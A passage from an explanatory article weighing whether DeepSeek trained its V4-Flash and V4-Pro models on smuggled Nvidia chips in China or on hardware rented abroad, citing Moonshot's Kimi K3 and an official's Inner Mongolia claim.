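One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on smuggled servers in China and V4-Pro in a rented data centre abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, makes this easier to believe because it has the same trace as V4-Pro, matching the GB200 or GB300. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If he was right, Moonshot used powerful Nvidia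 chips without bringing them into China before it released Kimi K3.

But the smugglers may also have started handling more kinds of systems than The Information's sources knew about. People can take a rack apart and ship its trays separately, and Nvidia has also designed smaller GB200 systems. Dealers who preferred eight-chip servers may still have sold other systems, especially if a customer was willing to pay. DeepSeek may also have rented the chips for both models, in which case the smuggling account would be wrong about V4 altogether.

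The hint is therefore weak, but it bears on the part of the official's statement that matters most legally. The official described one model trained on Blackwells at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. DePue's results suggest two models and two kinds of hardware, and the larger model fits a smuggled cluster less well. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro abroad, the official could still have been right about a cluster in Inner Mongolia that trained V4-Flash.
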